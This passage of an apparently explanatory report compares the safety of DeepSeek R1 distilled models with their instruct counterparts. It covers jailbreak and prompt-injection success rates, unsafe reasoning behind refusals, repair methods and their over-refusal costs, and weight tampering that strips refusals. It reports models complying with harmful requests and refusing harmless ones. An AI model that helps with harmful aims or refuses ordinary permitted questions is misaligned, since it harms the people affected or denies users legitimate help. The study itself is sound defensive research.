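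The totals also combine safety losses on some topics with gains on others. On policy-breaking requests, the starting model was more than 20 points safer than the student on topics such as security risks, but 11 points less safe on hate and toxicity. Over-refusal hardly changed. The starting model fully or partly refused 8 of 250 harmless requests, and the student 13.

Attack success rates don't distinguish a vague unsafe answer from a detailed one. Zhou and colleagues therefore took the policy-breaking requests on which both models had failed and had two scoring models rate how helpful each answer was. The student's answers were rated more helpful, and so more harmful. In the phishing test, its skill at manipulating the victim averaged 1.96 out of 5, against 1.61 for the starting model. Llama 3.3, the starting model, graded that test, so it was scoring its own output as well as the student's.

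The same two models compare differently in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues tested them on CHiSafetyBench, which combines multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content with open questions that a model should refuse. The student scored lower than its starting model on the multiple-choice questions (82.58 per cent against 87.43), but it refused more of the open questions (55.08 per cent against 52.48) and gave half as many harmful answers (3.46 per cent against 6.91). These percentages are consistent with a set of 463 open questions, which would mean 16 harmful answers against 32. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama's pre-training included little Chinese and that DeepSeek's training samples made up for it. That would also explain why refusals did not rise in the English tests, but they did not test this.

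Li and colleagues report the largest deterioration. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, one class of attack succeeded 58.6 per cent of the time against the 70-billion-parameter student and 7.9 per cent of the time against its starting model. They identify the starting model as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but DeepSeek says it was version 3.3. If they did test 3.1, part of the gap may reflect differences between the two Llama releases, because Dombrowski and colleagues found that 3.3 complied with harmful requests much more often than other Llama models. Most of the English tests also found a deterioration, but the size of this one is doubtful.

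### Students beside instruct models of the same size

Zhang and colleagues ran the other five students through the same Chinese tests and compared each with an Instruct model. They describe the results as safety before and after distillation, but for these five the table really compares two ways of tuning the same raw model. All figures are percentages, with the instruct model first and the student second:

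| Size | Risky content recognised | Open questions refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.50 / 54.44 | 58.96 / 58.96 | 15.77 / 7.13 |
| 7B | 70.01 / 66.50 | 64.15 / 60.48 | 7.13 / 3.02 |
| 8B | 69.18 / 76.45 | 60.69 / 59.40 | 3.67 / 3.02 |
| 14B | 91.64 / 81.88 | 63.93 / 59.40 | 0.00 / 1.30 |
| 32B | 87.68 / 82.13 | 63.71 / 62.85 | 0.00 / 0.86 |

The 14-billion-parameter student fell furthest behind its instruct counterpart at recognising risk, while the 8-billion student did better than its counterpart. Differences in refusal were small at every size. The three smallest students gave fewer harmful answers than the instruct models, while the 14- and 32-billion students gave a few and their counterparts gave none. Averaged over all six sizes, the students gave harmful answers less often than the instruct models (3.13 per cent against 5.58), but they also handled the question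 responsibly less often (50.65 per cent against 55.58).

In this test, refusing less did not mean giving more harmful answers. The 14-billion-parameter student refused 59.40 per cent of the questions and answered 1.30 per cent harmfully. It answered the other 39 per cent or so without causing harm, but a tester who measured only refusals would count all of those answers as failures.

The students were consistently worse than the instruct models at handling discriminatory content. All six recognised it less often and refused fewer questions about it. The 7-billion-parameter student recognised 36.09 per cent of it, while its instruct counterpart recognised 61.52 per cent. This weakness may be specific to Chinese or to this benchmark, since the 70-billion-parameter student improved on hate and toxicity in the English test.

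Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, measured a wider range of behaviour in four students of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scoring only the final answers. They compared the two smallest students with general-purpose Qwen2.5 instruct models, but those students were built from Qwen's mathematical versions, so even the raw models differ in these two pairs.

The paper's averages also need care. For toxicity and ethics, the instruct average includes a Qwen3-4B model that has no distilled partner in the study. Recalculating from the results for individual models, with only the four matched pairs, gives these averages:

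| Behaviour under a neutral prompt | Instruct models | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, 0 to 100 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped responses, per cent | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Correct moral judgements, per cent | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions, per cent | 0.7 | 32.0 |

The distilled models refused almost a third of harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, whereas the instruct models answered nearly all of them. In the published averages, moral accuracy fell from 59.1 to 52.5 per cent, but most of that drop disappears when the unmatched model is removed.

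The average rate of stereotyping more than doubled, almost entirely because of the 1.5-billion-parameter student, whose rate was 39 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for its instruct counterpart. The other three students were within one percentage point of their counterparts. Average toxicity was nearly equal in the students and the instruct models, but the averages describe none of the four students well. Toxicity was higher than in the instruct counterparts for the 1.5- and 8-billion-parameter students and lower for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter ones.

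The students leaked less personal information than the instruct models. Kini and colleagues put details such as e-mail addresses into the prompt and then asked for them. When the prompt encouraged disclosure, the instruct models leaked the details in 96.5 per cent of cases and the students in 49.7 per cent. When it discouraged disclosure, the rates were 22.4 and 5.1 per cent. However, the students were also less likely to decline questions about events after their training data ended. They declined 8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the instruct models.

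The paper's headline safety figure comes from HADES, a set of harmful requests, on which attacks succeeded about 20 per cent of the time against the instruct models and about 80 per cent against the distilled ones. Zhou and colleagues found no gap that large between the 70-billion-parameter student and its starting model in any of their tests, and no student exceeded 7.13 per cent harmful answers in Chinese. The choice of test questions evidently matters as much as the choice of model, so a single safety figure for distilled models would be of little use.

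### Whether larger students are safer

On the Chinese test, larger students were generally safer. Their recognition of risky content rose from 54 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to about 82 per cent at 14 billion, then levelled off. Harmful answers fell from 7.13 per cent at the smallest size to 0.86 per cent at 32 billion, then rose to 3.46 per cent at 70 billion. The 32 and 70 billion models also differ in family and kind of starting model, so that rise can't be attributed to size alone.

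Li and colleagues found the opposite among the distilled models when they looked at resistance to attack. Their study covers 32 open models of 3 to 235 billion parameters from 13 families. They used about 22,000 prompts from five sets of harmful requests, and sent 4.6 million requests in all. A model called Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B classified each response nine times, and the majority verdict counted. To rank the models, the researchers took each one's worst result on each set:

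$$\text{ASR}(m) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\max_{a}\,\text{ASR}(m,d,a)$$

Here $m$ is the model, $d$ is the set of requests and $a$ is the attack condition, which may be no added attack. If a model resists every attack but one, its score is its result under that one attack.

By this measure the R1 students were among the three most vulnerable families, with Mistral-v0.3 and Seed-OSS. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones among the R1 students and in the gpt-oss, Qwen and Llama families. Only Google's Gemma models were safer at larger sizes. Li and colleagues conclude that size and safety have no consistent relation, and differences in training between models of the same family could easily hide such a relation.

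The two studies measure different things. A larger model may be better at detecting risk in a plain question yet be just as easy to manipulate, or easier. Kini and colleagues' results follow neither pattern. Stereotyping was concentrated in the smallest student, while toxicity under a neutral prompt was lowest at 7 billion parameters and about equally high at 1.5 and 14 billion.

Deployers therefore can't use parameter count in place of a safety test. Larger models do have more dangerous knowledge, so a large student's failure can do more harm than a small one's, even if both refuse equally often.

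### Unsafe reasoning behind a safe answer

Zhou and colleagues found cases in which R1 listed ways into an organisation's network in its chain of thought, then noted that this would be illegal and declined to help. The final answer is a refusal, but anyone who can read the chain of thought, including everyone who runs the weights themselves, has the list. In a milder pattern, the model identifies the danger early and looks for a legitimate version of the task, so its reasoning contains related general information that the user could not readily misuse.

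Zhou and colleagues scored the two parts separately. For the 70-billion-parameter student, the percentages of unsafe text were:

| Test | Answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 77.7 | 79.8 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The jailbreak figure for answers is 3 points lower here than in the paper's main results, so small differences in these tables are not reliable. In every row, however, the chain of thought is less safe than the answer. R1 shows the same pattern on all four tests.

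Scoring only the chain of thought would also miss failures, as Li and colleagues' figures for four other reasoning models show. Without any added attack, the models wrote an unsafe chain of thought in 10.93 per cent of cases and an unsafe answer in 10.79, and one or the other was unsafe in 16.31. The overlap follows from

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{thought}) + P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{either})$$

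which gives about 5.4 per cent. So about half the unsafe answers came after reasoning that the judge had passed as safe, and about half the unsafe reasoning ended in a safe answer.

A study's conclusion can depend on its scoring rule. With reasoning switched off, these four models had an attack success rate of 9.30 per cent. Switching it on raised the rate slightly, to 10.79 per cent, when only the answers were scored, but by three-quarters, to 16.31 per cent, when unsafe reasoning also counted.

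The choice of attack can change which of two models looks safer. In May 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a later model distilled from R1. Under the strongest attack that Li and colleagues used, it was almost level with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B when unsafe content in either the reasoning or the answer counted (37.25 per cent unsafe against 36.49), but clearly worse when only the answer counted (22.47 per cent against 17.81). Under a weaker attack, it was safer than Qwen3-8B by both measures.

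A safety report should therefore give three rates: unsafe reasoning, unsafe answers, and responses where at least one was unsafe. A deployer who hides the chain of thought from users can focus mainly on the answers. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights can't, because the people who download them will see everything the model writes.

### Where in the chain of thought models refuse

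An ordinary chat model must start its reply with a refusal or an answer. A reasoning model could decide whether to refuse before its chain of thought, during it or at the end. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried to find when two small models distilled from R1, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B, make this decision. They assembled 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts and had each model write five chains of thought per prompt, then five answers from each chain. Each answer received a compliance score between 0 (refusal) and 1 (full help).

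The test compares how much the scores vary across all answers to a prompt with how much they vary once the chain of thought is fixed. Suppose one chain always leads to refusal and another always to full help. The standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers and zero within each chain, so the difference between the chains accounts for all the variation. In all four models, fixing the chain of thought reduced the variation considerably, which means the prompt alone had not determined the outcome. In gpt-oss-20B, the remaining standard deviation was only 0.003, so the reasoning almost always determined the answer.

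To find where in the chain of thought the outcome is settled, the researchers chose 32 prompts for each of two models that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its chain of thought. They cut each chain after every sentence and generated ten new continuations from each cut. In the 8-billion-parameter R1 student, the outcome was mostly settled within the first few sentences, and often by the first. In gpt-oss-20B, it took shape more gradually. Because of how the prompts were selected, the finding doesn't cover those that a model always refuses or always answers.

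The wording of the student's first sentence could matter more than its meaning. For one request about identity theft, the 8-billion-parameter student refused in all 15 continuations when the opening described somebody else asking the question. When the opening treated the question as a problem to work out, the average compliance score was 0.98. The same two sentences had much the same effect on the 7-billion-parameter student, which started from a different model but imitates the same teacher. A third opening affected the two students differently, producing mostly refusals in the 8-billion student and an even mixture of refusals and compliance in the 7-billion one.

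Unlike gpt-oss-20B, the students have no training in reasoning about safety policies on record, and on these prompts their reasoning seems to carry out an early choice more than it weighs one. This has a practical consequence for testing. If a prompt gets a harmful answer with probability $p$, then $n$ independent attempts produce at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At $p = 0.2$, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89 per cent of the time. A tester who samples one answer per prompt would record a refusal in four cases out of five and miss how easily a user can succeed by retrying.

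### Why distillation might change safety behaviour

One possible cause is that DeepSeek's training samples contained too few refusals. They almost certainly contained some, because distilled models built on raw models refused about 60 per cent of the Chinese questions, nearly as many as the instruct models. However, some of that behaviour may come from other chatbots' refusals in the pre-training text.

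The evidence better supports the idea that students copied the teacher's habits, good and bad. In all six tests by Zhou and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter student moved away from its starting model in the teacher's direction. On the jailbreak test, R1 was safer than the starting model, and the student improved. If distillation only eroded existing safeguards, the student should have become worse on that test too. The similar effects of opening sentences in two students also fit this explanation, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students inherited the association from R1.

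A second possibility is that any further training moves a model away from the behaviour its safety training gave it. Kini and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when nobody intends it. This could be a main cause of the changes in only one of the six students, the 70-billion-parameter model. Its increases in unsafe responses fit the explanation, but its improvement on jailbreaks and in Chinese does not.

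Kini and colleagues tried to measure such drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $P$ is the reasoning model, $Q$ the instruct model and $y$ a response to prompt $x$. The value is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as $P$ writes text that $Q$ would find improbable. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student scored 12 on short factual questions, 27 on ethics questions and 357 on the prompts for toxicity. A model called s1.1-1.5B, fine-tuned on a curated set of reasoning demonstrations, scored 294, 410 and 474. It was also the more toxic of the two. Under a neutral prompt without worked examples it refused every ethics question, but with five examples in the prompt it refused almost none.

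The figures are only suggestive. They cover one model size, and longer responses raise the divergence even if the difference per token stays the same. The comparison model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but the student started from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so the figures measure the distance between two separately trained models, not how far the student moved from its own starting model. Kini and colleagues call the analysis diagnostic, not causal.

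A third explanation is that distillation makes a model follow instructions more closely, including harmful ones. Li and colleagues propose this to explain why the strongest attacks often succeed against the students. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, prompt injections that came directly from the user succeeded 33.7 per cent of the time against the 70-billion-parameter student and 15.8 per cent against its starting model. Injections hidden in other material succeeded equally often against both. If the student follows the user's instructions more closely, that would explain why only the direct injections succeeded more often against it.

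Obedience to the system prompt, the instructions a deployer places before the conversation, can explain only some of the results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored about 8 for toxicity whether the system prompt was neutral or demanded offensive language. The 8-billion-parameter student followed the system prompt much more closely, scoring 20 when the prompt was neutral, 50 when it demanded offensive language and 13 when it forbade such language. But the 7- and 14-billion-parameter students were less toxic than the instruct models when told to be offensive, and the students as a group leaked fewer personal details when encouraged to leak them.

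These causes can operate together, and comparisons of finished models can't separate their effects. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one starting model on the same reasoning samples, with refusals added for only one copy, and test both copies and the starting model. None of the five studies did this. Of the three explanations, imitation of the teacher currently fits the most results, because it explains both improvements and deterioration.

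### Whether the findings hold for newer models

None of the studies described here, including the two published in 2026, tested a model released that year. The newest model Li and colleagues tested dates from December 2025, and Kini and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. The findings about the six R1 students are therefore unconfirmed for current distilled models.

Some of the findings extend beyond those six. Unsafe reasoning behind safe answers also appears in Qwen3 and GLM-4.5-Air, both from 2025. The weaknesses of early distilled models are less likely to appear in newer ones, because developers can change a model family's safety quickly. Under one attack, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B gave unsafe responses 16.76 per cent of the time, compared with 1.97 per cent for the reasoning version Alibaba released in July 2025. DeepSeek's own distilled model of May 2025 resisted that attack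 better than Qwen3-8B.

Anyone assessing a 2026 student model needs new measurements. They should run the same test, without guardrails, on the student, its exact starting model and the instruct model of the same size. The test should cover every language the product will support and collect several answers to each prompt. If the starting model is a raw base model that can't be usefully tested, the assessor can still tell which of the other two is safer, but not how distillation changed the student's safety.

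## Restoring safety behaviour after distillation

A developer or deployer whose student model fails its safety tests can retrain it, usually through further supervised fine-tuning, this time on harmful requests paired with refusals. Methods differ mainly in who writes the refusals and whether a chain of thought precedes them. Published methods have reduced harmful answers from the R1 students by anywhere from almost nothing to nine-tenths. Several also made the student refuse harmless requests or lowered its scores in mathematics and science.

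*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied six repairs to the same students. In the table, "harmful" is the average rate of harmful answers on three sets of requests (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak), "over-refusal" is the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused, and "reasoning" is the average score on four mathematics and science tests. All figures are percentages.

| Repair | 7B harmful | 7B over-refusal | 7B reasoning | 8B harmful | 8B over-refusal | 8B reasoning |
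|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 1.2 | 69.2 | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 45.4 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 21.9 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| SafePath | 57.6 | 0.0 | 69.6 | 49.7 | 0.4 | 66.4 |
| SafeChain | 50.5 | 0.4 | 69.3 | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 49.9 | 2.4 | 68.2 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| SafeKey | 41.7 | 7.2 | 67.9 | 25.1 | 8.0 | 62.9 |
| ThinkSafe | 39.2 | 0.4 | 69.6 | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

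ThinkSafe is the researchers' own method, so they were comparing rivals with their own work. They trained every version with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights $W$ alone and learns a small correction made of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

Here $r$ is the width of the thin matrices (32 in these tests) and $a$ is a scaling factor. Training so few numbers takes little compute and tends to preserve the model's other abilities.

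### Short templated refusals

DirectRefusal trains the student to write one fixed thought, that it should not answer, and then refuse. It takes about 1,000 examples, and nobody has to write reasoning for them. But the training also causes over-refusal, and the 8-billion-parameter student refused half of the harmless XSTest prompts.

Uneven results across tests are another warning sign. After DirectRefusal, the same student gave harmful answers to 0.64 per cent of StrongREJECT requests but 32 per cent of HarmBench requests, which suggests that it had learned to recognise a style of request more than harm itself. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, also found that DirectRefusal damaged scientific reasoning, lowering the 7-billion-parameter student's GPQA Diamond score from 53.0 to 39.9.

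SafePath needs only 400 examples to teach the student to begin its chain of thought with a reminder to think about safety. It does not train the rest of the reasoning. In tests by Lee and colleagues, SafePath had almost no effect on harmful answers at 7 billion parameters.

The researchers also tested whether reasoning before a refusal matters by removing it from the refusals in ThinkSafe's training data and changing nothing else. They score safety as the average of the three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate, so lower is better. Without the reasoning, the average rose from 29.5 to 44.4 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter student and from 19.1 to 33.7 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter one. A very small Qwen model improved slightly, but for the R1 students the evidence favours refusals with reasoning.

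### Safety reasoning written by a stronger model

In SafeChain, the full-size R1 writes the reasoning and answers for 40,000 training examples. The method samples five answers to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if a guard model classifies all five as safe. STAR-1 has a large teacher model reason from written safety policies, and a judge model then selects the best 1,000 examples. SafeKey uses STAR-1's data and adds a training signal meant to strengthen the student model's internal recognition of danger.

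STAR-1 gave the 8-billion-parameter student the lowest rate of harmful answers in the table, but the student's reasoning score fell by 3 points and its over-refusal rate was 12 per cent. STAR-1 was much less effective for the 7-billion-parameter student.

SafeChain can make a model less safe. When Shen and colleagues cut its data to 1,000 examples, the average attack success rate on the 7-billion-parameter student rose from 66.7 to 70.5 per cent. With the full data, harmful answers by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on StrongREJECT rose from 4.5 to 39.0 per cent. The selection rule may be partly to blame. If R1 answers a prompt safely half the time, the chance of five safe answers in a row is

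$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

so the training set contains mostly prompts that R1 already handled well, and few of the difficult ones.

Shen and colleagues based their own method, AdvSafe, on difficult prompts. An attacking model rewrites 1,000 harmful requests until each gets past DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model that also serves as the teacher. The teacher then explains the request's real aim, how the wording disguises it and why to refuse, and writes a polite refusal. Fine-tuning takes 20 to 60 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. The average attack success rate on the 7-billion-parameter student fell from 66.7 to 6.7 per cent, and its average score on five ability tests stayed about the same.

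This is the largest improvement reported for any R1 student, but all 1,000 examples end in refusals, and the researchers did not test for over-refusal. They also had a second model check the judge's verdicts on HarmBench. It confirmed a change from unsafe to safe in only 146 of 252 cases, mostly because it had not rated the original answer unsafe. The student may therefore have been less dangerous before the repair than the main result suggests, although the second model also rated nearly all the new answers safe.

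### Refusals the student writes itself

ThinkSafe needs no stronger model. Its developer takes a frozen copy of the student and puts an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The copy answers harmless prompts without any such instruction. A guard model, Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B, discards unsafe responses. The developer then removes the instruction and trains the student to give the same responses without it, minimising

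$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of harmful prompts. The harmless part rewards the student for continuing to answer ordinary questions as before, which probably explains why ThinkSafe caused so little over-refusal.

The whole process took about three hours on two data-centre processors for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it will take longer for larger student models. Reinforcement learning with a safety reward took 21 hours and gave slightly better reasoning but a worse safety average (37.0 against 29.7, where lower is better).

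Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the student can already recognise harm, and that a model without earlier safety training may be unable to. This matters for the R1 family because five of its six students started from base models. ThinkSafe cut the rate of harmful answers by 17 per cent in the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student, 32 per cent in the 7-billion and 52 per cent in the 8-billion, compared with 78 per cent in Qwen3-8B. A developer can check for the problem before training by telling the student to refuse harmful prompts and measuring how often the guard rejects its responses. The guard rejected responses to 12.9 per cent of these prompts from the 1.5-billion-parameter student, compared with 0.5 per cent from the 8-billion one.

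### Safety data mixed with reasoning data

Training on refusals alone can make a model worse at solving problems. To prevent this, the China Unicom team included reasoning examples in its roughly 50,000 training samples, and ThinkSafe uses harmless prompts for the same purpose.

Zhang and colleagues report that safety in Chinese improved significantly after the repair, with no notable loss of reasoning. They did not compare their repair with SafeChain or STAR-1, so the result doesn't show whether the mixture or the amount of data caused the improvement.

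This repair covers the 32- and 70-billion-parameter students, which neither Lee and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues repaired. Because China Unicom has published the repaired weights, a deployer can download them and skip the training. The remaining work is then mostly testing, especially checking whether refusals have improved in English and other languages as well as in Chinese.

### Choosing among several answers

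Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe an option that can supplement retraining. They taught ordinary instruct models to reason about safety, then drew eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. Unsafe answers also tended to leave the model in an internal state close to its starting model's.

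They therefore kept whichever of the eight answers was furthest from the starting model by this measure. Attack success fell by 28 to 35 per cent on average across three tests, while scores fell by about 8 per cent on school mathematics and about 11 per cent on general knowledge. The host has to generate eight answers and also run the starting model, which requires a lot of computation for a busy service.

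### Who should write the safety data

The case that Lee and colleagues make for the student's own refusals rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let $p$ be the student before repair, $\alpha$ the probability that its response to a prompt passes the guard, and $p^+$ its own responses with the unsafe ones removed. For any source $r$ of safe training responses,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

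The term $-\log\alpha$ is the same whoever writes the responses. The remaining term is zero only if the student writes them, so training on its own filtered responses changes the student least. ThinkSafe comes close to this minimum but doesn't reach it, because the instruction to refuse alters what the student writes. The mathematics also concerns how to preserve the student's existing behaviour, and doesn't show that the smallest change is enough to make the student safe.

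Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student on each other's refusals. The Qwen model's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. The R1 student's reasoning also declined, but its safety average improved by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 when it trained on its own refusals.

Shen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about self-generation. The average attack success rate against their 7-billion-parameter student fell from 66.7 to 6.7 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and to 26.0 per cent with Qwen3-235B, but only to 62.1 per cent when the student wrote its own training data. They present this as evidence against ThinkSafe, but the student's task was very different in the two methods. In ThinkSafe, the student refuses a request that the instruction has already labelled harmful. In this experiment, it apparently had to explain how a successful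 attack worked, and training on those explanations was hardly more effective than training on bare refusals of the same attacks, which left the success rate at 62.6 per cent.

The same paper reports an attack success rate of 31.3 per cent for ThinkSafe with 1,000 examples, which is better than STAR-1 (46.9) and SafeChain (70.5), even though stronger models wrote the data for both. The experiment therefore shows that a small model analyses attacks poorly, but provides little evidence about whether its simple refusals are good training data. A strong teacher still had an advantage on easier material. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote its analyses for the original requests, before the attacking model had disguised them, attack success averaged about 21 per cent.

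Pathmanathan and Huang compared seven teachers, mostly models distilled from R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on six learners. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer learners. Small teachers did more damage to the learners' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about half its score after training with the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation as its teacher. The learners were instruct models that already had safeguards and had no long chains of thought to preserve, so these results apply only loosely to restoring safety behaviour in a model distilled from R1.

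The three sets of findings are compatible if a teacher's value depends on how well it explains harm and how closely its reasoning resembles the student's. Parameter count is a poor guide to either. DeepSeek-V3.2 comes from the company that made R1, and its traces left most R1 students' abilities intact, while Qwen3-0.6B lost 10.5 points on school mathematics. Shen and colleagues suggest that mismatched reasoning styles caused the loss, and the ThinkSafe team makes a similar argument. A strong teacher related to the student's original teacher may therefore meet both conditions. Confirming this would require changing only the teacher, with the prompts, number of examples and training settings fixed, and measuring harm, over-refusal and reasoning together, which none of the three studies did.

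### The cost in refused harmless requests

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested versions of the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 that had been repaired with SafePath or STAR-1. The unrepaired model refused 1.6 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts. SafePath raised this to 41.2 per cent and STAR-1 to 36.4 per cent.

For a service that receives 10,000 harmless requests a day, those rates would mean:

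| Model | Refused if every request resembles XSTest | Refused if one in twenty does |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 160 | 8 |
| SafePath | 4,120 | 206 |
| STAR-1 | 3,640 | 182 |

XSTest prompts are harmless but written to sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Most services receive few of them, so the right-hand column, which assumes the model answers everything else, is closer to ordinary use. For a pharmacy or a security firm, the middle column could be much closer.

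Lee and colleagues measured over-refusal of 0.0 per cent for SafePath and 2.4 per cent for STAR-1 on the same student and the same test, which in the worst case means none and 240 of the 10,000 requests. Chance can't explain the gap between SafePath rates of 0.0 and 41 per cent, since with 250 prompts the standard error of the higher rate is only about 3 points. The strength of the training might explain it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments SafePath hardly reduced harmful answers, whereas the version that Fu and colleagues tested never fulfilled a harmful request that appeared in full. Models repaired with SafePath can evidently behave quite differently, so a deployer can infer little about over-refusal from the method's name.

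Both repaired models refused more, including many harmless questions that sounded dangerous, but they were still unreliable because they helped with harmful aims that did not sound dangerous. Fu and colleagues also split harmful aims into pieces, so that no piece stated the whole aim, and asked a neutral question that required the model to combine them. The unrepaired student fulfilled the harmful aim in 66 per cent of cases, the STAR-1 version in 45 per cent and the SafePath version in 18 per cent.

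### Why the repair doesn't bind people who hold the weights

All of these retraining methods change the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can reverse the change with the same kind of fine-tuning, using harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in tests on Llama that such tampering can remove nearly all of a model's refusals. The ThinkSafe and AdvSafe experiments did not train the repaired models further, so it is unknown how much additional training their refusals would survive.

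An attacker often doesn't need to train anything. DeepSeek's unrepaired students are still available to download, and if a developer publishes a LoRA repair as a separate file, a user can leave it out. A hospital that fine-tunes a repaired student on its own records may also weaken the refusals accidentally.

Retraining is therefore worthwhile where the host controls the weights and users can only send prompts. It also helps people who download a model in good faith. If a determined attacker has the weights, only gaps in the model's knowledge can limit the harm, and removing hazardous material from the training data is part of the decision about release.

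### Choosing a repair and testing it

1. Measure the unrepaired student's harmful answers, over-refusal and reasoning, and keep a copy of it for comparison. Set the acceptable limit for each before training starts.
2. Consider replacing the student. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, unrepaired Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 26.0 per cent of the time and scored 76.1 on reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter R1 student reached 24.9 and 67.6 only after ThinkSafe. With the same repair, Qwen3-8B fell to 5.6 per cent.
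3. If the student has to stay, try its own filtered refusals first, because they put the least reasoning at risk. For the 32- and 70-billion-parameter students, test China Unicom's published versions as well.
4. If the guard rejects more than about a tenth of those refusals, or harmful answers stay above the limit after training, use a strong teacher, preferably one related to the student's original teacher. Have it explain why each request is harmful, and add harmless prompts with full answers.
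5. Train at two or three strengths and keep the weakest version that meets the limit on harmful answers.

The chosen version then needs the following tests, run beside the unrepaired copy with the same settings:

| Test | Sign of a failed repair |
|---|---|
| Three sets of harmful requests from sources not used in training, ten answers each, with reasoning and answer scored separately | One set improves far more than the others, or the answers improve and the reasoning doesn't |
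| XSTest and 1,000 harmless requests from the deployer's own records | Refusals exceed the limit on either |
| Harmful aims scattered through long documents | The model refuses plain requests but fulfils these |
| Recent mathematics and science problems, and the deployer's own tasks | Scores fall by more than the difference between repeated runs |
| Harmful and harmless requests in every supported language | The gains appear only in the training language |
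| A second judge on 200 of the responses | The judges disagree about most of the improvement |

If the model refuses none of 250 harmless prompts, its true refusal rate on such prompts could still be about 1.2 per cent, or 120 in every 10,000. Any later fine-tuning or quantisation changes the weights again, so all the tests have to be repeated on the new copy.

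## Deciding whether the weights can be released

A developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Safety retraining offers little protection here, because anyone with the weights can undo it. Before releasing the weights, the developer therefore has to judge what the model could do for someone who has removed its refusals and trained it further.

Three developers have described how they decide whether to release a model's weights. In August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss for harm to see how dangerous it could become. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab assessed its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy with conditions for its future releases.

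### Setting the risk areas and the limits

DeepSeek assesses four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a system. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek gives a model a separate level in each area and ignores its overall benchmark ranking. The reason, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), is that a model can trail the leaders overall and still be worryingly good at one task.

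The level depends on how the model compares with others that already exist. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and the Chinese technology site IT之家 describe the conditions for publishing weights as follows:

| Level | The model's ability in the area | What DeepSeek requires |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessment |
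| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the frontier | Analysis against the red lines, mitigation, committee approval, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

The frontier means the most capable models that anyone offers, including closed ones. A red line is a level of risk that the company will not accept. Publishing the weights releases all of a model's abilities at once, so the decision has to be based on the area with the highest level. For example, a model at L1 in biology and L3 in cyberattacks has to be treated as an L3 release.

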